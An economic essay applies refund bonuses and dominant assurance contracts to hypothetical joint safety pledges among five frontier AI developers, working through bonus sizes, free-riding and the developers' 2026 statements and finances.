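# Funding refund bonuses large enough to move trillion-dollar AI developers

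## Refund bonuses and conditional AI safety pledges

A refund bonus is a payment that the sponsor of a conditional pledge promises to everyone who signs it if too few others sign. The economist Alexander Tabarrok described the idea in 1998 as part of what he called a dominant assurance contract, a way for private parties to pay for public goods. A public good, such as a lighthouse or a flood defence, serves people whether or not they helped pay for it, so each person would rather somebody else paid.

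Caution in building artificial intelligence is partly a public good. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI) bears the losses from its own restraint, while the benefit of safer technology also reaches its competitors and the public. During 2026 the leaders of several frontier developers called for a slower pace, and some of them added that competition limits what one company can do. A pledge that takes effect only when enough companies sign would address that problem, and a refund bonus might induce them to sign. But a bonus large enough to sway a villager may be too small to influence a company worth a trillion dollars.

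### The dike

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, illustrates the problem with people living on a plain beside a rising river. A dike six feet high will certainly hold the water back, and a lower one is useless. Each resident either helps build the dike or stays at home. The table gives one resident's payoff under three rules.

| Rule | Resident's choice | Payoff if the others stay at home | Payoff if the others help |
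|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | Stay at home | 0 | 950 |
| No contract | Help | −100 | 900 |
| Work starts only if enough people come | Stay at home | 0 | 950 |
| Work starts only if enough people come | Help | 0 | 900 |
| Work starts only if everyone comes | Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Work starts only if everyone comes | Help | 0 | 900 |

Without a contract, each resident does better by staying at home whatever the others do, so nobody builds the dike and the plain floods. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Tabarrok, following Amartya Sen and David Schmidtz, separates two problems within it. If the others help, the resident has a reason to free ride, because the dike will stand anyway and staying at home yields 950 instead of 900. If the others stay at home, the resident has nobody to free ride on but is deterred by the prospect of losing 100 on a dike that will not hold. Tabarrok imagines a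 town that could flood even though every resident would refuse on principle to free ride, because they don't know that the others feel the same.

An assurance contract binds its signers only if enough parties sign, so they need not fear wasting their effort. In the story, the mayor announces that work will start only if enough people gather at the town hall. This removes the loss of 100 but leaves the gap between 950 and 900. According to Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), crowdfunding works on the same principle, since donors get their money back if the total falls short, and this has helped entrepreneurs raise billions of dollars but does not fully eliminate free riding.

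The mayor can go further and make the contract depend on everyone signing. Each resident is then pivotal, meaning that one signature decides whether the contract reaches its threshold, and free riding becomes impossible. Everyone helping is now a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. Unfortunately, everyone staying at home is also an equilibrium. With 25 residents, Tabarrok counts more than 33 million equilibria, and the dike stands in only one of them. (His count wrongly includes the 25 cases with a single absentee, who would gain by turning up, but the total hardly changes.) If agreeing takes even a little effort, such as walking to the town hall, only two equilibria remain, one in which everyone comes and one in which nobody does. Pessimism can then be self-fulfilling, because residents who expect the others to stay away will save themselves the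 walk, which gives the others a good reason to do the same.

### Adding the bonus

Under Tabarrok's remedy, a sponsor offers N people a contract with three terms, (F, S, K). If fewer than K people sign, the sponsor pays each signer the refund bonus F. If K or more sign, each signer pays S, and the sponsor provides a good worth V to every resident. A signer therefore gets F if the contract fails and V − S if it succeeds, while someone who refuses gets nothing if it fails and V if it succeeds.

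If the threshold is unanimity (K = N), a single refusal makes the contract fail, and anyone who refuses gets nothing. As long as F is above zero and V exceeds S, signing is better whatever the others do, which makes it a dominant strategy. Even a resident who expects failure can gain F by signing, so pessimism is no longer self-fulfilling.

*The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)* gives an example with dollar figures. Frank and his fellow villagers can have a paved road if all of them sign a contract. Each villager who signs spends $1 in transaction costs, then pays $9 if the contract succeeds or receives a $2 bonus if it fails. If everyone signs, each villager comes out $5 ahead, which implies that the road is worth $15 to each. If Frank signs and the others refuse, he comes out $1 ahead after his transaction costs. If he refuses, he gets nothing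 in either case. In symbols, F = 2, S = 9, V = 15 and c = 1, where c is the signing cost, meaning what a party spends or risks by signing, whether or not the contract succeeds. Without the bonus, Frank would lose $1 if he signed and the others refused, and with a 50-cent bonus he would still lose 50 cents.

If all the villagers reason this way, no one ever has to pay the $2. Tabarrok compares this with Diamond and Dybvig's model of bank runs, in which a promise to repay every depositor prevents the run that would make those repayments necessary. The comparison depends on people believing the promise, and Tabarrok assumes a contract that a court would enforce.

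Signing is no longer dominant when the threshold is lower than unanimity. If the road needed every villager but one, and all the others had signed, Frank would get $15 by refusing and $5 by signing. Tabarrok shows that if nobody randomises, exactly K people sign in every equilibrium and the good is still provided, because each extra signer earns the bonus until the threshold is in reach. He gave the same account in a talk for Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*. The theory does not determine which K people sign, and everyone would prefer not to be one of them. If the sponsor can keep refusers from using the good, as with a toll bridge, signing is dominant at any threshold.

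No bonus can make a contract succeed if its success would leave the signers worse off. If S exceeds V, in Tabarrok's equilibrium K − 1 people sign and the rest refuse, so the contract fails by one signature and the sponsor owes every signer a bonus. A contract can also fail when people value the good differently and each knows only their own valuation. In one of Tabarrok's cases, with many people and valuations spread evenly between zero and a maximum, a profit-seeking sponsor's contract succeeds only about half the time. A sponsor who cared more about the outcome than the profit could ask less of each signer and succeed more often.

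Some terms change meaning when the signers are AI developers. V, the value of success, is what a firm gains when the pledge takes effect, before subtracting its own cost of compliance. S becomes the joint cost, which is what a firm gives up by complying while the other signers comply too. Villagers pay S to the sponsor, who uses it to build the road and keeps the surplus. But nobody receives the revenue a developer forgoes by waiting, so the sponsor of a safety pledge earns nothing when it succeeds and must have another reason to want it to succeed. Staying out may also be worth more to a developer than to Frank. Frank only keeps his $9 and saves his transaction costs, while a developer outside the pledge can take customers from rivals that the pledge restrains. The extra profit from those customers is the outsider's gain, G.

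### What developers have promised

A developer that slows down alone is like a resident who turns up at the river and finds nobody else there. It would suffer a loss, the unilateral cost, that a threshold pledge never requires a firm to bear. Some measures would help if every developer adopted them but would be costly and ineffective for one alone. For these, AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks developers' commitments, has recommended that a developer commit to act if it gets assurance that all the others will, and explain how it could get that assurance. This is effectively an assurance contract without a bonus.

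Anthropic has rewritten one of its promises to take account of rivals. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out safeguards it must add as its models reach specified levels of capability and risk. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were missing, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under an assurance contract, a pause would depend on whether competitors also stopped, rather than on how far behind they were.

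In July 2026, employees of the frontier developers wrote in a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that automation, but did not ask for a pause. The 1,171 signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", the same belief that keeps Tabarrok's residents at home.

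The people who signed the statement did not necessarily agree on a remedy. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, valued the statement for creating common knowledge that developers may need to coordinate, and hoped they would start designing mechanisms before the government stepped in. A plain assurance contract depends on common knowledge, and Tabarrok warns that any gap in it can undo the equilibrium in which everyone signs. With a large enough bonus and a unanimity rule, a firm would not need to know what its rivals believe.

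In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps that differ in how much they depend on others. The first is for each developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally. The second is for companies in democratic countries to adopt common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. This requires the other companies to take part, and it requires government support for the forms of coordination that raise legal problems. The third requires agreement with authoritarian governments.

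Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the replies came within hours. Elon Musk, who runs xAI (now SpaceXAI), wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said that the details needed working through. Only Altman made a commitment in his reply, saying that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. According to the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, he also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Outlook India reported that Musk later said research itself was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, a much weaker measure than limiting the rate of training.

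David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves voluntarily, and said that refusing would show their appeals to be a bid for regulatory capture. This test is too strict, because a firm can sincerely want joint restraint and still decline to bear the cost of acting alone. A unanimous pledge with a bonus large enough to cover the signing cost would be a fairer test, because a firm that believed V exceeded S would have no reason to refuse.

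### Developments from October to December 2026

AI developers took several more unilateral steps in the autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, which a White House accord had meanwhile encouraged across the industry. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and adopted a 14-day wait before a newly trained frontier model may help develop its successor, according to Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026). OpenAI, which had paused some of its training in September, promised to publish a commercially sensitive measure of its models' progress.

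The blogger thezvi judged in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had given evaluators the full employee-like access it had unconditionally promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

The larger proposals still depend on other developers. On 22 November Pachocki suggested that developers commit to common capability limits and cross them only after meeting agreed milestones for monitoring their models. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) notes that he named neither a first limit nor a starting date, and *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (Exame, 2026) notes that he announced no agreement between companies. Eight days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked every frontier developer to join a commitment never to build superintelligence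 in a way that surrenders human control. According to *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026), they complained that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival developers follow comparable standards.

A binding contract would need a verifier and a consequence for a breach. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman named neither. Their preferred measure, perplexity, shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A sponsor would have trouble enforcing the proposed limit because outsiders cannot measure it.

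Amodei, by contrast, wants the limits in law. Diario TI reports that he proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much more capable model to build its successor. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days. The two rules may not cover the same models, but the difference gives a rough idea of how much longer a developer might wait if its competitors had to wait too.

Nobody appears to have offered a frontier developer a refund bonus. The public proposals of 2026 rely on example, voluntary agreement and legislation. Refund bonuses are rare elsewhere too. The evidence Tabarrok cites in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* comes from laboratory experiments he ran with Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas.

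### Three example pledges

This section uses three hypothetical pledges, each modelled on something developers have discussed, to quantify the idea. The five developers named at the beginning are eligible to sign (N = 5), and each pledge takes effect when K of them have signed.

| Pledge | What each signer undertakes | What exists already |
|---|---|---|
| Access pledge | To admit outside evaluators with ongoing, employee-like access | Unilateral promises by Anthropic and OpenAI, only partly fulfilled |
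| Release pledge | To delay the release of each new frontier model until it passes outside tests | Outside testing before release, often without power to block it |
| Pacing pledge | To limit the rate of frontier training for a year | Anthropic's six-week delay; proposals for common limits |

The access pledge requires the least of its signers, and two of the five firms have already accepted its main term unconditionally. It would be useful for bringing in Google, Meta and xAI and for holding all five to the full promise. A developer outside the pledge would gain little from it directly, since evaluators alone do not stop a signer from training or selling a model. Under the release pledge, an outsider could sell a new model while the signers waited for test results, and under the pacing pledge it could overtake them.

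Chinese developers are outside all three pledges. Amodei acknowledged in September that US companies' lead over them limits how far democracies can slow down. With K = 5, a refusal by any of the five would still make the pledge fail, so the absence of Chinese developers does not by itself prevent a refund bonus from working. But foreign competition lowers V and raises S, most of all for the pacing pledge. If it pushes S above V for even one of the five, a unanimous pledge fails however large the bonus is.

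## How large a refund bonus must be

The smallest refund bonus that will persuade a firm to sign makes its expected payoff from signing equal to its expected payoff from refusing. Tabarrok makes this comparison for people who are risk neutral, meaning they care only about their average payoff, and who decide without seeing what the others choose. The same method works for the five developers. Suppose signing costs each of them $0.5bn (c = 0.5), which might cover legal advice, management time and the risk of an antitrust complaint. All the dollar figures are illustrative.

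### Unanimous pledges that benefit every signer

Suppose also that all five must sign and that each would gain if the pledge took effect. A firm that refuses gets nothing, since its refusal makes the pledge fail. A firm that signs spends c, then gets V − S if the other four sign or F if any of them refuses. If p is its estimate of the chance that the other four will sign, it should sign when

p(V − S) + (1 − p)F ≥ c.

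The bonus must therefore be at least (c − p(V − S)) / (1 − p).

Suppose a firm would gain $2bn from success after its own cost of compliance (V − S = 2), but sees only a one-in-five chance that the others will sign. Its expected gain is $0.4bn, which is $0.1bn less than the $0.5bn signing cost. A bonus of $0.125bn makes up the difference, because the firm has a four-in-five chance of receiving it. If the firm put the chance that the others will sign at one in four or better, it would sign without any bonus. If it were certain that somebody would refuse, it would break even with a bonus of $0.5bn. Any bonus above the signing cost therefore makes signing the best choice whatever the others do, as long as V − S also exceeds the signing cost.

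Tabarrok notes in a footnote that the bonus must exceed the cost of agreeing to the contract, but that its exact size beyond that is not material. He adds that a tiny bonus also protects the sponsor, who would lose little if a party refused by mistake. If a pledge requires all five firms to agree, the sponsor owes bonuses only when at least one refuses, so at most four firms can collect. A sponsor who offered $0.6bn to each firm would therefore risk $2.4bn.

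A firm worth a trillion dollars needs no larger a bonus than a firm worth a hundredth as much, unless signing costs it more. Of the three example pledges, the access pledge probably comes closest to costing large and small firms the same, because admitting evaluators takes little revenue from a developer, although one with valuable secrets might think it has more to lose. The offer also makes firms more confident in one another, because each knows that the other four have received it. Each therefore has reason to raise its estimate of p, and a higher p reduces the bonus it needs.

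### Firms that would lose if the pledge took effect

Now suppose that success would leave a firm $5bn worse off (V − S = −5), as it might with a pacing pledge. The firm would sign only as a bet that the pledge will fail. The table compares the bonus it would need, calculated from the same inequality, with the bonus for a firm that gains $2bn from success.

| Firm's estimate of the chance that the other four sign | Bonus needed if it gains $2bn from success ($bn) | Bonus needed if it loses $5bn from success ($bn) |
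|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.125 | 1.875 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 545 |

As p approaches 1, the bonus the losing firm needs grows without limit, because the firm becomes almost certain to suffer the loss and not receive the bonus.

This makes a refund bonus a poor way to win over a single reluctant developer. Suppose four firms would gain $2bn each and the fifth would lose $5bn. A bonus of $0.6bn makes signing the best choice for the four. The fifth can work this out, so it expects all four to sign and refuses however large the bonus is. The sponsor then pays the four $2.4bn in total and gets no pledge.

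If all five firms would lose, the outcome is much the same. Tabarrok's result for such contracts implies that four of them sign. None of the four wants to withdraw, because each would give up F. The fifth firm doesn't want to join, because its signature would bring the pledge into effect and cost it $5bn. If the bonus were $6bn, which is enough for a firm that puts p at one half, the sponsor would owe the four signers $24bn when the pledge failed by one signature.

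Something similar happened on a tiny scale when a blogger offered to review a book if at least ten people sent him $20, and to return $25 to each of them if fewer did. Panickssery reports in *Dominant assurance contract experiment 2* that nine people paid, so the blogger lost $45. A single offer can't confirm the theory, and he couldn't know how much the nine wanted the review, but he had wondered when he made the offer whether he was simply giving away money.

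A firm that would lose if the pledge took effect must be paid when it does. If the sponsor promised the losing firm $5.5bn for a pledge that took effect and $0.5bn for one that failed, the firm would break even whatever the others did, and slightly larger payments would make signing its best choice. But the sponsor would have to pay the $5.5bn whenever the pledge took effect, whereas a well-chosen refund bonus costs nothing then. If each of the five firms stood to lose $5bn, the sponsor would have to pay $27.5bn.

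When only one firm loses, the other four could in principle compensate it. They gain $8bn between them, which leaves $0.5bn after they pay the fifth firm $5.5bn and cover their own signing costs of $2bn. If their gains were slightly smaller, they could not cover both amounts, and no arrangement among the firms alone could bring in the fifth.

*Civic Crowdfunding for Agents with Negative Valuations and Agents with Asymmetric Beliefs* (Damle, Moti and colleagues, 2019) proposes another way to deal with people who would lose from a project, such as the neighbours of a planned rubbish dump. It sets up one fund for the project and another against it, and whichever reaches its target first decides whether the project goes ahead. Contributors to the other fund receive refund bonuses. This suits a project that a majority can impose on a minority. But a developer has no reason to pay into a fund against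 a unanimous pledge, since it can block the pledge for free by refusing to sign.

### Pledges that one firm can stay out of

A sponsor might lower the threshold to four of five firms so that one reluctant firm could no longer block the pledge, but this brings back the free-rider problem. Bonuses can still rule out the equilibria in which failure is certain, as Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) note in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, but people may fail to coordinate on who contributes how much.

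Let a be the chance that the pledge takes effect if a particular firm signs, and r the chance that it takes effect if the firm refuses. Tabarrok has each party compare the expected payoff from signing, which is (1 − a)F + a(V − S), with the expected payoff from refusing, which is rV. For a developer, the comparison must also include the signing cost and the outsider's gain, G. The firm signs when

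(1 − a)F + a(V − S) − c ≥ r(V + G).

Suppose V = 12 and S = 10, so a signer still gains $2bn from success, and a = 0.8 and r = 0.6. Before counting the bonus and the outsider's gain, the firm can expect $1.1bn from signing and $7.2bn from refusing. The bonus must make up the $6.1bn difference, but the firm would receive it only one time in five, so F must be at least $30.5bn. If an outsider could also take $5bn of extra profit from its restrained rivals (G = 5), F would have to be at least $45.5bn.

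The same firm would sign a unanimous pledge without any bonus. A four-of-five pledge can take effect without this firm only if the other four all sign, so r is also the chance that they would all sign a unanimous pledge, assuming the rule does not change their behaviour. A 0.6 chance of gaining $2bn is worth $1.2bn, more than twice the signing cost. Letting one firm stay out therefore raises the bonus this firm needs from zero to $30.5bn.

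The bonus is this large because each firm doesn't know whether the pledge will fail without its signature. If the firms could predict one another perfectly, a bonus just above $0.5bn would be enough. Four would sign and end up with $1.5bn each, while the fifth would have $12bn, or $17bn with the outsider's gain. If two firms refuse to sign because each wants to be the fifth, the pledge fails.

Economists call this a volunteer's dilemma. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes the same problem among owners of assets that are worth more together than apart. A sale needs several owners to accept, but those who hold out can earn more. According to the abstract quoted there, a refund bonus removes the equilibria in which the sale is sure to fail. It also makes a sale more likely in the symmetric mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which every owner accepts with the same probability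 and is indifferent between accepting and holding out.

For the five developers, with V = 12, S = 10, c = 0.5 and no outsider's gain, that equilibrium is as follows.

| Refund bonus per signer ($bn) | Chance that each firm signs | Chance that at least four sign | Most the sponsor could owe ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 19% | 2.7 |
| 2.1 | 60% | 34% | 6.3 |
| 6.0 | 70% | 53% | 17.9 |
| 20.9 | 80% | 74% | 62.7 |
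| 123.9 | 90% | 92% | 371.6 |

The first few billion dollars raise the chance of success the most. After that, each increase in that chance makes free riding more attractive and the bonus less likely to be paid, so the next increase costs far more.

A firm that is confident in the others is therefore the hardest to persuade. Damle and colleagues recognise this problem in crowdfunding and propose a second reward, which depends on what each person reports about the project's prospects. A scoring rule compares the reports and sets the reward so that people can expect to earn the most by reporting honestly. The rule works with as few as three people, but five developers who talk to one another could coordinate their reports.

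The calculation also changes if firms can watch one another sign. Damle, Moti and colleagues (2018), in *Designing Refund Bonus Schemes for Provision Point Mechanism in Civic Crowdfunding*, point out that people who can see the running total have no reason to contribute early if the bonus stays the same. They all wait until the deadline, and the project may fail in the last-minute rush. The paper's remedy is a bonus that shrinks over time.

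Letting firms see each other's decisions can also remove the need for a bonus. If five firms sign a unanimous pledge in a fixed order, and everyone knows that each would gain $2bn from it, the last firm will sign once it sees four signatures. The fourth firm can foresee this and signs too, and so on back to the first. Under a four-of-five rule, once one firm irrevocably rules out signing, the pledge needs all four of the others, so they sign and it takes effect. However, the most stubborn developer is not bound by it, and that may be the developer whose restraint mattered most.

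### When only the firm knows what success is worth to it

A sponsor can't observe V directly, because it depends on how much a company's leaders fear an accident, a public backlash or a race with their rivals. A company that hopes to be paid also has a reason to understate V. In Tabarrok's model of private valuations, each party knows its own value but only the distribution of the others' values. A company in that position does best to sign if its V is above some cutoff, which a larger F lowers and a larger S raises.

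In Tabarrok's example with many people and evenly spread values, the sponsor sets the threshold at about half the group, the contract succeeds about half the time, and the bonus F must roughly equal S. One signature among many hardly ever decides the outcome, so a party has almost the same chance of enjoying V whether it signs or not. Signing is then a bet at even odds in which the signer pays S if the contract succeeds and receives F if it fails, and the bet is fair when S and F are equal. With 101 people and a maximum value of 1, Tabarrok gives the exact relation as F = 1.1723S − 0.0865.

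The answer is similar with five firms. Suppose each firm's V is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $20bn, S is $10bn, and the pledge takes effect if any three firms sign. Ignoring the signing cost, a firm offered a $10bn bonus signs if success is worth more than $10bn to it. A firm exactly at that cutoff expects $3.125bn whether it signs or refuses. The pledge takes effect half the time, and when it fails the sponsor owes up to $20bn.

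For Tabarrok's sponsor, S is a price, so the sponsor can offer a larger bonus and charge more to match, which leaves the cutoff, and therefore the expected profit, unchanged. Lattimer and Zubrickas (2023), in *Refund bonuses and revenue equivalence*, likewise find that refund bonuses don't change a project developer's expected revenue when information is imperfect. The sponsor of a safety pledge collects nothing from the signers, so it can't recover the bonus this way and can reduce S only by asking the firms for less restraint.

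Private values also weaken the case for unanimity. With the same spread of values and a signing cost of $0.5bn, a bonus of $0.53bn attracts exactly the firms for which V exceeds S. Each firm has an even chance of being one of them, so all five sign only one time in 32. A bonus of $10bn raises the chance of success to about 47 per cent, but it does so by attracting firms that value success at as little as $2.8bn. These firms sign in the hope that another will refuse, and lose up to $7.2bn if none does. The average payout is about $19bn, including the times when the pledge succeeds and the sponsor pays nothing.

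Reducing the uncertainty helps more than enlarging the bonus. In another of Tabarrok's examples, the values of 100 people follow a bell curve, and the best threshold rises from half the group to all of it. He puts the chance of success at over 99 per cent, but his figures imply about 90 per cent, because 99.9 per cent is the chance that any one person signs. Even 90 per cent is far better than one half. If a sponsor could establish that every developer's V exceeds its S by more than the signing cost, a bonus slightly above the signing cost would again be enough. Spending money to find out what a pledge would cost each firm might therefore save a great deal on the bonus.

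### When the bonus is too large

A bonus can also be large enough to make people prefer failure. Zubrickas (2014), in *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses*, studied crowdfunding in which people choose how much to offer. The organiser announces a target and a bonus pool, B. If the offers fall short of the target, everyone gets their money back, plus a share of the pool proportional to their offer.

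*Referral-Embedded Provision Point Mechanisms for Crowdfunding of Public Projects* (Chandra, Gujar and Narahari, 2016) restates his theorem for projects whose total value exceeds their target. If the pool is no larger than the difference, equilibria exist, and in all of them the offers add up to exactly the target. If the pool is larger, there is no equilibrium in which people choose definite amounts.

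*Donation-Based Crowdfunding with Refund Bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2019) uses the example of a town that wants to raise $10,000 to renovate a park. Suppose the residents value the renovation at $12,000 in total, and one of them values it at $120 and has offered $100. If the offers just reach the target, she gains $20. If she lowers her offer by a cent, the campaign fails and she collects about 1 per cent of the refund bonus pool. A pool of $2,000 would give her $20, so she has no reason to lower her offer, but a pool of $3,000 would give her $30.

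The same reasoning applies to the whole town, whose residents gain $2,000 between them if the campaign succeeds. With a bonus pool of $3,000, at least one resident would get more from failure than from success, however they divide the cost, and would lower their offer. But once the total is below the target, each resident can increase their share of the pool by offering more, which pushes the total back up. With a pool of exactly $2,000, the only equilibrium has everyone paying the same fraction of what the park is worth to them, in this case five-sixths. Economists call such payments Lindahl prices.

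The organiser rarely knows the total value in advance. Cason and Zubrickas explain that too large a bonus can then make success less likely, because it makes failure more attractive if people value the project less than expected. In the park campaign, a bonus of 10 per cent of each offer would have this effect if the total value were below $11,000.

Zubrickas's limit does not carry over directly to a pledge that a firm can only accept or refuse, because the firm can't reduce its pledge slightly. Tabarrok's appendix shows that a contract can still succeed when F is larger than V − S, because a signer who withdrew would get nothing instead of F. The limit would apply more directly if each developer chose how much restraint to offer, such as how many days to delay a release, and the sponsor set a target for the total.

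A similar limit applies if the firms can make side deals. If a pledge requires all five firms to sign and is worth $2bn to each, its success gives them $10bn in total, ignoring signing costs. If one refuses, the other four each receive a bonus of F, or 4F in total. Once F is above $2.5bn, that total exceeds $10bn, so the four could pay the fifth to refuse and all five would be better off.

For the four-of-five pledge without an outsider's gain, success is worth $20bn to the group, with $12bn for the firm that stays out and $2bn for each signer. Three signers could claim bonuses if the pledge failed, so the firms as a group would gain more from failure if the bonus, F, were above about $6.7bn. In the symmetric equilibrium, a bonus of that size gives the pledge a 55 per cent chance of success. Persuading the uncertain firm would take a bonus of $30.5bn, more than four times the $6.7bn limit.

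### Joint cost, unilateral cost and market value

The inequality for a pledge that one firm can stay out of can be rearranged to separate the stakes:

F ≥ (c + aS + rG − (a − r)V) / (1 − a).

The term a − r is the chance that the firm is pivotal. With a = 0.8 and r = 0.6, every extra $1bn of joint cost raises the necessary bonus by $4bn, and every extra $1bn of outsider's gain raises it by $3bn. An extra $1bn in the value of success lowers it by only $1bn, because the firm would probably enjoy that value without signing. Convincing developers that joint restraint is worth more to them therefore reduces the bonus less than cutting the cost of restraint by the same amount. Under unanimity, however, r is zero, so an increase in V offsets an equal increase in S.

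The signing cost has the largest multiplier, at $5bn for every $1bn, but it is normally much smaller than the joint cost.

The joint cost and the outsider's gain are also connected, because an outsider takes some of its extra profit from the signers. If the $5bn in the example came equally from the four signers, each would lose another $1.25bn. S would rise to $11.25bn, and the necessary bonus from $45.5bn to $50.5bn.

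These inequalities leave out the cost of pausing alone because, even without a bonus, the threshold ensures that no developer has to do so. A developer might lose $40bn by pausing while its rivals continued, but only $3bn if they all paused together. For a unanimous pledge, a sponsor should use the $3bn figure to calculate the bonus.

Signers can still face the unilateral cost if the sponsor writes the terms badly. If signers had to hold back their models while other firms were still deciding, and a month's wait cost a firm $3bn, the bonus would also have to cover that $3bn. The sponsor can avoid this by starting all obligations after the last necessary signature. Undetected cheating is harder to avoid. A signer that complies while a rival secretly continues bears nearly the full unilateral cost until somebody discovers the breach, so a firm that distrusts the verification will expect to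 gain less from a successful agreement and may expect to lose.

A company's market value matters only to the extent that the pledge would change it. If a joint pledge lowered a trillion-dollar developer's expected profits enough to take 1 per cent off its market value, S would be about $10bn. The lost profits and the fall in market value are two measures of the same loss, so adding them together would count it twice.

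## What a pledge would cost each developer

A sponsor could estimate the order of magnitude of a pledge's joint cost (S), signing cost (c) and outsider's gain (G) from the developers' finances and from the work that OpenAI and Anthropic paused without payment during 2026. Nobody has offered such a pledge, so company accounts do not list these amounts.

### Company finances in late 2026

Anthropic's finances are the easiest to examine because the company went public in November. The offer price of $83 a share valued it at $1.5tn, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* reported that the shares closed their first day at $97.17, valuing the company at nearly $1.8tn. Both valuations include stock options and restricted shares. Without them, the share count in International Business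 Times' *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range* implies a valuation of about $1.1tn at the offer price.

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.56bn in the second quarter to $16.96bn in the third. Its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, had reached $81bn by 31 October, $10bn more than a month earlier. Its bills are growing too. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts its purchase commitments and leases at $900.9bn, nearly all for computing, with $70.7bn due in the year to September 2027.

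The figures for OpenAI are less certain. Two reports based on unnamed sources value the company at $1.25 trillion but differ on how much it raised. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), citing Bloomberg, gives $11bn, while Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, citing CNBC, gives $15bn. The last valuation OpenAI itself confirmed was $852bn in March, according to The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026). Interfax-Ukraine also gives third-quarter revenue of about $10bn, roughly 50% more than in the second quarter. That is hard to reconcile with Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), also based on unnamed sources, because $10bn a quarter is only $40bn a year. The estimates below use the lower figure.

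The other three developers belong to larger companies. xAI is part of SpaceX, whose market value also covers rockets and satellites. At $1.5tn, Anthropic was worth nearly as much as Meta, according to a BBC comparison cited in Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). In July, Google's parent, Alphabet, raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to between $195bn and $205bn, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet’s stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026).

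| Developer | Latest figures | Stock market | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Worth $1.25tn; revenue about $10bn and adjusted operating loss $10.9bn in the third quarter | Private; listing expected in 2027 | Unnamed sources for the valuation; press reports for the rest |
| Anthropic | Worth $1.5tn at the offer price; run rate $81bn; commitments $900.9bn | Listed in November 2026 | Company filings and market price |
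| Google | Capital spending of $195–205bn planned for 2026 | Listed as Alphabet | Company plan, as the press reported it |
| Meta | Worth somewhat more than $1.5tn | Listed | BBC comparison of market values |
| xAI | Parent company worth just under $2tn | Listed through SpaceX since June 2026 | Market price |

### Five ways to price a delay

The simplest estimate of what a week's delay would cost a developer is its weekly revenue. Anthropic took in about $1.3bn a week in the third quarter and $1.6bn a week at its October run rate, while OpenAI took in about $0.8bn. But a developer keeps selling its old models while it waits to release a new one, so a delay only postpones its growth. If a delay shifts a company's whole growth path by one week, the revenue lost over a year is the difference between its weekly revenue at the end of the year and at the beginning. Anthropic would lose about $1.6bn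 from a week's delay if it expected its revenue to double within the year. A week's revenue overstates the loss for a company growing more slowly than that and understates it for one growing faster.

This still assumes that all growth comes from new models. *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that models less than six months old brought in over 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter. Much of that money may have come from existing customers who switched from an older Claude model and would otherwise have kept paying for it.

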